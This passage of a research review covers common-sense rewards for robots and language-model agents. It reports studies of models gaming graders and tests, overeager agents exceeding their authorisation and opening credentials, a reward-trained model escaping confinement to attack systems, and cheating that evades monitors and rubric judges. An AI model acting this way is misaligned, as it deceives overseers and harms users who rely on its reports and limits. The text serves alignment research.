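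None of the three judges was the model that gave feedback during the search, which reduces the risk that ROOT only learned to produce what that model rates highly. But one judge, Gemma 4 31B, comes from the same company as Gemini, and all three worked from the same kind of evidence, videos and a task description. The ratings can also be badly wrong. LAPP's trot received 3.94 out of 5 although its measured score was 0.0%, and Language to Rewards received 4.61 with a measured score of 9.8%. The measured score for a trot multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a single failure can bring it close to zero. Even so, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings cannot establish correct coordination on their own.

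People compared pairs of videos for the canter and the two ant tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is small, especially since the pooled rivals included Eureka's policies, whose measured scores on these tasks were below 2%.

It is also unclear how often ROOT would do this well. The researchers tested one selected policy per method and task, and the spread they report comes from rerunning that policy rather than repeating the search. If most generated rewards fail, as Cardenoso and Caarls found, a second search could produce a different ranking. The trot did transfer to a physical Go2, where it kept a steadier rhythm over 7 or 8 trials than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a hand-engineered reward.

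ROOT's tasks test only part of what a common-sense reward has to cover. The ant's instruction was to keep its body low and stable, so the method had to turn a stated preference into code. No task contained anything the robot could damage. For the trot and pace, the researchers also required every reward to include terms for orientation, body height, time with the feet in the air, gait timing and foot spacing, so much of the knowledge about walking well came from people.

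### Scoring behaviour from images

A model that can judge a video could also supply the reward itself, without writing any code. In the simplest version, which Cardenoso and Caarls describe, one network converts the camera image and a sentence about the goal into a list of numbers each, and the reward is how similar the two lists are. Another approach is to show a vision-language model many pairs of images, ask which image in each pair is closer to the goal, and train a reward function on the answers.

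In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing vision-language model on videos from 24 datasets of robots, people and simulations. They took 11 evenly spaced images from each video and labelled them in order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The model learned to estimate this number from an image and a description of the task. A second version learned to tell whether a task was complete, and a third learned to tell which of two images came later.

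They then used each version as the reward for a simulated robot arm that had already learned by imitation. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress estimates as the reward, and to 60.7% with a reward that had access to the simulator's true state. When the same vision-language model supplied the reward without the special training, the success rate was 54.4%. Adding the three rewards together produced 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. These differences are small. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and success rates varied by about 1 to 3 percentage points between evaluations.

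The effects were larger on real robots. A robot attempted each task 60 times, and the model scored images from the attempts. A program duplicated the best attempts to give them more weight, kept the useful beginnings of others, and discarded the rest. The robot then learned by imitating what remained. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Scores from the unspecialised model | Scores from the specialised model |
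|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

A general-purpose model's scores can therefore do harm. In the drawer-opening task, they led the robot to learn from the wrong attempts, and its success rate fell by more than half. Special training solved this, but on a separate test even the specialised model's output matched the exact progress label only 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing among 11 labels.

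A progress score is still a task reward. Its training labels are based on the passage of time in the videos, so a robot that breaks a vase while opening a drawer makes as much progress as one that doesn't. A model might give an image of the broken vase a lower score because it looks unusual, but its training doesn't require this. To cover side effects, a designer would need videos in which people had marked the damage, or would have to ask the model separately whether anything had gone wrong.

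### A classifier for everyday morality

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a language model could steer an agent towards moral behaviour in text adventure games, where players type commands and read what happens. The researchers annotated the morality of actions across 25 games so that they could score an agent's conduct separately from its points. They then used a language model with some training in ethics to steer CALM, a leading agent for such games at the time. The paper reports that this made CALM behave more morally without reducing its performance.

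A program can combine such a classifier with the game's reward in more than one way. Suppose an agent estimates that stealing a lamp would eventually bring 6 points and asking for it would bring 4. If the program subtracts 10 from the estimate for any action the classifier labels wrong, theft drops to −4 and the agent asks for the lamp. The program makes this deduction only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent's underlying estimate of the points doesn't change. The designer could instead subtract the 10 from the reward, and training would then also lower the value of earlier steps that lead to the theft. Either way, someone has to choose the size of the deduction and how certain the classifier must be for it to apply.

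The result shows that knowledge of everyday morality from text can change what a reward-seeking agent does, even when other actions would earn it more reward. But a text game describes every relevant fact in words. A robot's camera images come without labels such as "theft", and the same arm movement may be stealing a lamp or tidying it away, depending on who owns it.

Researchers have since built similar tests for agents that act in simulated homes, many of which use a language model to plan. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one with 750 tasks, including explicit requests such as "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". Of eight agents, the most cautious refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. In another test in the survey, many agents could perceive a hazard but did not produce a safe plan. This is a reason to have something other than the planner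 check the plan, as the morality classifier did.

### Naming what matters and enforcing it

A language model can also identify which things in a scene matter, while another method sets their weights in the reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this with corrections from a person. When someone tells a robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature in the robot's reward, broadens it to the distance to any electronic device, and removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then infers the weights from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning.

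The second change supplies knowledge the owner never stated, since the owner didn't mention the phone. In simple simulated rooms, the researchers compared the full method with an earlier one that could only add features. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, the earlier method scored 1.00 when the correction called for a new feature, but only 0.59 when it called for broadening an old one. The full method did better than the other methods overall, including in tests with a robot arm.

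This division suits the strengths of each source. Demonstrations show how far people stay from a laptop, but the reason has to come from language, which seldom provides a weight. The method still depends on the owner seeing the robot do something wrong and saying so, and the robot may already have damaged a laptop by then.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent even the first accident. A language model identifies unsafe relations between objects in a scene, such as a full cup above a laptop, and a filter restricts the robot's movements to prevent them. For example, a barrier function based on the distance from the cup to the laptop would slow the cup as it approached and stop it at the laptop's edge.

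The language model doesn't choose a penalty or score the robot's behaviour here, so the robot cannot earn reward by finding situations that the model misjudges. A policy that trains behind the filter can still benefit from a gap in the rules that leaves a shorter route open. The filter also depends on the names it receives. If the vision system mistakes a closed laptop for a tray, the filter will let the cup pass over it. If the cup is empty, the filter will force an unnecessary detour.

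*LEASH* (2026) adds a similar layer around robots controlled by a general-purpose AI model. Its three checkpoints and the robot's planner share one safety policy. This keeps the checks consistent, but a hazard missing from the policy could get past all of them.

### Testing knowledge of physical danger

Such a filter can be no better than the language model's list of hazards. Google DeepMind has tested this kind of knowledge with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from the company, describes the common-sense constraints on a robot among people as innumerable and "long-tail", meaning that most of them rarely come up. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of ASIMOV and "constitutions", plain-language lists of rules for a model to follow. The researchers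 also amended the rules automatically, which could bring a model's answers closer to the desired ones.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented the second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests models on questions about injuries, a particular robot body's limits, and dangers that develop during a video. For example, a box may be too heavy to lift, and nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. The first example is a fact about the box and the robot, while the second combines a fact about hot liquid with a preference so widely shared that it hardly seems like a preference.

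Jindal and colleagues found that models performed differently on text than on images and video, and that they struggled to stay within the limits of a particular robot. Smaller models and those given less computing time typically did worse, which is a problem for robots that must react quickly. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model in the test broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to reason about the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which all date from 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

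More recent versions test what a model does with its knowledge. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model can refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, hold back tasks that the robot's movement model is unlikely to manage, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. In November 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes it as containing hundreds of commands that disguise unsafe requests.

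Asking for help is sensible because a model often cannot infer an owner's preferences from general knowledge. For example, some owners want a robot to throw away an open carton of milk, and others want it put back in the fridge. However, these tests cover only situations that the benchmark's designers thought of. A good result suggests that the model is more likely to recognise an unfamiliar hazard, but it doesn't measure how many hazards the model would miss in a particular home.

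### Checking the model against what happens

A serious objection to all three uses is that a language model produces plausible text, and a plausible rule may be wrong for the scene in front of the robot. An agent trained on the model's judgements may also learn behaviour that the model wrongly judges to be good. Supporters can reply that nobody has to accept the model's first answer, because repeated observation will expose its mistakes.

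Whether a language model can supply the missing common sense depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Liu and colleagues list invented details, faulty code and a poor match with the task as common problems in rewards taken directly from a language model. If the code refers to a sensor that doesn't exist, training crashes and the model can fix the error in the next round. But a term that runs and rewards the wrong thing causes no crash, so a person or another system has to watch the agent to catch the mistake.

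ROOT provides the best evidence that video feedback helps. On the canter and the two ant tasks, the full method had an average rating of 3.98 and an average measured score of 51.2%. Without the record of earlier experiments, these fell to 2.80 and 10.7%. Without the video feedback as well, they fell to 1.84 and 1.9%. The rewards the language model wrote unaided were therefore nearly useless for these movements, and most of the improvement came from trying rewards and keeping a record of the results. The researchers did not test the record without the videos, so it isn't clear how much the videos add to the full method.

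If the description of a video conflicts with the simulator's measurements of movement or survival, ROOT also has a rule to use the measurements. This protects the search from some of the errors behind LAPP's high rating for its trot, but only for quantities that the simulator already measures.

The evidence on exploitation is more limited. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, agreement between the progress model's scores and the simulator's true signals rose from 0.87 to 0.95 after training, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement should have fallen if the simulated arm had learned to exploit the progress model's errors. It rose because the arm reached successful states more often, and these were easier to judge. However, the training was short, at about 768,000 steps, and started from a policy that already behaved reasonably. An agent that trains for much longer, or starts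 with random movements, has more opportunity to find the model's errors.

Observation is least useful for rare accidents. A dragging leg is visible in every video, but if a robot breaks a vase in 1% of its deliveries, five recordings will show no breakage about 95% of the time. A simulator can run thousands of deliveries and count the broken vases if someone has put vases in the room and written a test for breakage. A language model can help by listing objects and accidents to include. If it lists something irrelevant, the designer loses a little time writing a test for it, whereas an irrelevant penalty in the reward could change how the robot behaves.

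## Does a model that already has common sense act on it when the reward omits it?

A language model can be the agent itself, as well as a source of common sense for another agent. Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, a model edits faulty code and earns a reward of 1 if the code then passes a set of tests, or 0 if it doesn't. This reward omits much of what a programmer takes for granted, such as fixing the fault rather than just satisfying the tests, and leaving unrelated files alone. The robot in the earlier examples started with no information about such preferences, whereas a language model can usually state them when asked. Since 2025, however, researchers have recorded many cases in which a model ignored them because doing so raised its score.

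### The pretrained model as a prior

Before reinforcement learning, a language model has already learned from text which responses are likely. This gives it a starting policy, π₀, which assigns a probability to every possible response y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common way of preserving what this policy contains, which is to charge the model for departing from it. Training then maximises

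J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the new policy π produces. It is zero when π is the same as the original policy π₀ and grows when π often gives responses that used to be rare. A model that always gave the same response would lose 4.6β if that response originally had a probability of 1%, because log 100 is about 4.6, but only 0.7β if the original probability was 50%.

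Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the response with the highest reward, however rare it was before. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

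J(π) = −β · KL(π, π*) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every policy. The first term is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for agents that take many steps, where y is the whole sequence.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior, so it combines prior knowledge with a task goal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, r(y)/β + log π₀(y), much like the earlier sum of a task reward and a common-sense reward. But log π₀(y) measures how usual a response is rather than how good it is, so it penalizes a brilliant repair as much as a trick that the pretrained model is equally unlikely to write.

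Suppose a fault is hard to repair. Before reinforcement learning, 90% of the model's attempts fail and earn nothing. Another 9% are honest fixes, which pass the tests half the time, so their expected reward is 0.5. The remaining 1% pass the tests without repairing the fault and always earn 1. The table shows the best policy for three values of β.

| | Failed attempt | Honest fix | Fix that only satisfies the tests |
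|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| β = 0.23 | 36.5% | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

At β = 1, the honest fix is still about 5.5 times as likely as the fix that only satisfies the tests, but the model has hardly improved. At β = 0.1, the model passes the tests nearly every time, but the test-only fix is about 16 times as likely as the honest one. No value of β raises the probability of the honest fix above about 32%. A developer who wants more passed tests therefore has a reason to lower β so far that the prior no longer protects the user.

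If honest fixes always passed too, they would stay nine times as likely at every β. When responses have equal rewards, the prior determines the choice between them, whereas for the first robot that choice depended on accidents of training. The prior loses influence as the gap between the rewards grows relative to β.

Choosing β well may not help much in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from π₀. In the research it cites, the penalty increased the written reward models earned at a given distance, but not the true reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives limited guidance on settings like β. For rules with a clear test, they mention the stricter option of setting the probability of every forbidden response to zero and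 keeping the others in their original proportions. This would work for swear words, but a designer who could write a reliable test for dishonest fixes could add that test to the reward.

### Cheating in spite of knowing better

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often AI models given programming and AI research tasks tampered with the scoring or found the stored answer instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that seeing the entire scoring function made cheating easier on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder.

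After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably claimed that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also added four different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, 14 of the 20 runs began with a plan to cheat.

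In these cases, ignorance of the preference does not explain why the model violated it. But asking o3 about the user's intention hints that something is wrong, so its answers don't show that it considered the user's wishes while planning. METR also says a model might treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed. People who did the same tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. But they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

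o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR therefore takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned during training, when similar behaviour probably did earn reward.

### What reinforcement learning changes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. According to the first copy's documents, the program that grades code rewards one way of writing a loop (style A), while OpenAI's leadership prefers another (style B). The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers compared how often each copy used style A. If the first copy used it in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%,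 the "grader gap" would be 60 points. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership's preference instead.

They applied this test to successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, so the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular. In a second test, one set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, and another set described the reverse. Which set the late version had read strongly affected whether it kept its promises, but made little difference to the early version's behaviour.

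The measure also worked on a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. The model's gap for one coding style rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. A second such model changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the model OpenAI released.

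In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus with far more faulty rewards, using 80 real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. They think an ordinary training run could plausibly look like this at a company that did not try hard to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model escaped its confined environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack.

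Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a rewarded form of misconduct. This roughly fits the formula for π*, which returns the prior unchanged when every response has the same reward but lets the reward outweigh the prior when a grader favours misconduct strongly enough. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary conversations would see behaviour that matches the prior and conclude that training had done no harm. Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they had weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training has this effect.

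By June 2026, models cheated often enough to interfere with measuring their abilities. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

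### Limits that users leave unsaid

Tampering with a test is a flagrant case. An agent that does its job but also deletes an unrelated file is the closest counterpart of the broken vase. Researchers call such behaviour "overeager". *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines it as going materially beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Examples include rewriting a whole module to fix one fault, or going ahead where any sensible assistant would have asked first.

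Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The coding agent Claude Code never exceeded its limits when the prompt stated them, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the prompt left them out. Removing the written limits raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model compared across agents. They suspect that an agent given explicit limits simply matches its actions against the text, so a test that states the limits would miss the problem.

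*SNARE* (2026) extended this kind of test to 24 types of overeager behaviour, with four agents, five models and 10,000 runs. In one task, the user asked the agents only to convert an old database to a new format. All four agents opened stored credentials, though the job only required them to refer to the credentials indirectly.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, in *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026), tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with hidden requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy or avoiding an irreversible mistake. A model could discover each requirement by exploring the simulated environment. The best model succeeded in 48.3% of the scenarios. Some failures may have occurred because the model didn't notice the requirement, so the score doesn't separate missing knowledge from disregard for it. Later models may do better.

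Explicit limits worked for Claude Code, but telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. The models and tasks differ, but so do the incentives. Deleting an unrelated file doesn't help a coding agent finish its task, so the agent has little reason to ignore a written limit. In METR's tests, cheating was the easiest way to get a high score. If this explains the difference, stating a preference works best when the model loses little reward by complying.

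OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had problems with "scope authorization": it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to report accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal's account, which Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, adds that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between laziness and scope authorization. The robot with the vase faced a similar trade-off, since a penalty large enough to prevent all damage could make it stay put. Neither report gives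 test results, so the size of the problem is unclear.

### Grading against a written rubric

A developer can try to close the gap by grading more than the tests. A rubric is a checklist written in ordinary language, with a weight for each item. Another language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the weight that the response earns:

R(y) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m)

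Here s_i is 1 if the judge accepts criterion i and 0 otherwise. In the coding example, suppose passing the tests has a weight of 6 and repairing the fault a weight of 4. The honest fix passes half the time, so its expected reward is 0.7, and the fix that only satisfies the tests earns 0.6. At β = 0.1, the honest fix is about 24 times as likely as the other, whereas before it was 16 times less likely. A single criterion covers every way of satisfying the tests without repairing the fault, so the designer doesn't have to list them. The judge's common sense replaces the hand-written tests that penalties and constraints require.

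However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one in such a sum. Here, the fix that ignores the fault still earns 0.6. The paper also describes treating several criteria as a single item that counts only if all of them hold. If the model earns reward only when the judge accepts both criteria, the honest fix earns 0.5 on average and the other fix earns nothing, which makes the honest fix over 1,300 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1.

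These figures assume the judge is right. If the judge always mistakes the other fix for an honest one, that fix earns a reward of 1 under either scheme. It is then about twice as likely as the honest fix with the weighted sum and 16 times as likely with grouping, as if there were no rubric. Grouping therefore amplifies the effect of the judge's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

### Can the model game the judge?

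One objection to using a judge is that a model that learns to exploit tests will also learn to exploit the judge. METR made this argument in 2025, warning that models could optimise for convincing the judge instead of following the user's intentions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models, which took no part in training, on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly accepted and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

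With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The model's scores kept rising, but in the panel's assessment its answers stopped improving. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often marking a criterion as met when it required two things and the answer contained only one.

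A model can also get a high score by claiming that its answers satisfy the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly did this even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight of its sample answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores could no longer be used to rank the answers to those prompts. The researchers then had the judge quote the text that supported each mark and ignore mere claims.

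Better judges clearly reduce this problem. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating in programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. This is evidence against the objection, but the models tested had not been trained against that judge, and such training would favor whatever cheating the judge misses.

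Suppose that the judge in the coding example always catches the obvious trick and gives it no reward, but misses a subtler trick with a prior of 0.001. If the subtle trick earns 1 and the honest fix 0.5, the trick is still 1.6 times as likely as the honest fix at β = 0.1. The user would be worse off in one respect, because the remaining cheating is harder to notice. METR cites findings from OpenAI that training models not to exploit a task can make their cheating harder for a monitor to detect. It prefers to use the monitor to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring, instead of punishing the model whenever the monitor catches it.

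Even a perfect judge would not correct a rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the stronger judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised scores for completeness by about one point but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

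The likely reason, as with hand-written rewards, is that the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer bad. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for correctness and things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. Their evidence is a correlation, because they did not retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric. They also ran each training setup only once, and language models did all the judging.

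Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model gains less from tailoring its answers to a fixed checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training begins. Only the second method can add a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot, and only if its search reveals the omission.

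### Training on a written specification

Unlike a rubric, which usually belongs to a single prompt, a written specification of conduct applies to everything a model does, so it is the closest counterpart of a common-sense reward shared across tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to an early version of this idea, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. It guides training with a fixed set of principles that apply to every task. A principle such as "do only what the user has authorised" would cover deleted files, stolen credentials and altered tests without naming any of them.

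A developer can use such a document before training on tasks, to change the starting policy, or during it, as part of the reward. The first use is fragile on its own. If the document lowered the prior of the fix that only satisfies the tests from 0.01 to 0.001, that fix would still end up 1.6 times as likely as the honest fix at β = 0.1, as with the subtle trick.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Anthropic reported in 2024 that models that had learned to exploit simpler flaws sometimes later overwrote their own reward, and that training them to be harmless did not change how often they did so. But the models are now old, and harmlessness training covers less than a full specification would.

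The documents in Højmark and colleagues' experiment were also a kind of written specification, since they described what OpenAI's leadership wanted. When the documents also described a grader with the opposite preference, the later versions of o3 often followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may similarly change what a model believes will earn reward without changing what it prefers. A model that merely expects a grader to reward honesty will behave just like an honest one while the grader is present.

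METR is more hopeful about using a specification throughout training. Its tests were more like the environments where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow instructions and principles. METR suggests that more training in following instructions and principles, in a wider range of environments, might be enough to stop models from trying to exploit tasks scored by a program. None of these experiments tested this by training the same model with and without a full specification on tasks where cheating earns more reward.

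Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of the specification from the effect of the judge that applies it. If the specification forbids altering the tests but the coding reward still favours it, the outcome depends on the size of each reward. To remove this conflict, a developer has to apply the specification to the coding tasks as well, with a judge that can recognise a violation in thousands of lines of code.
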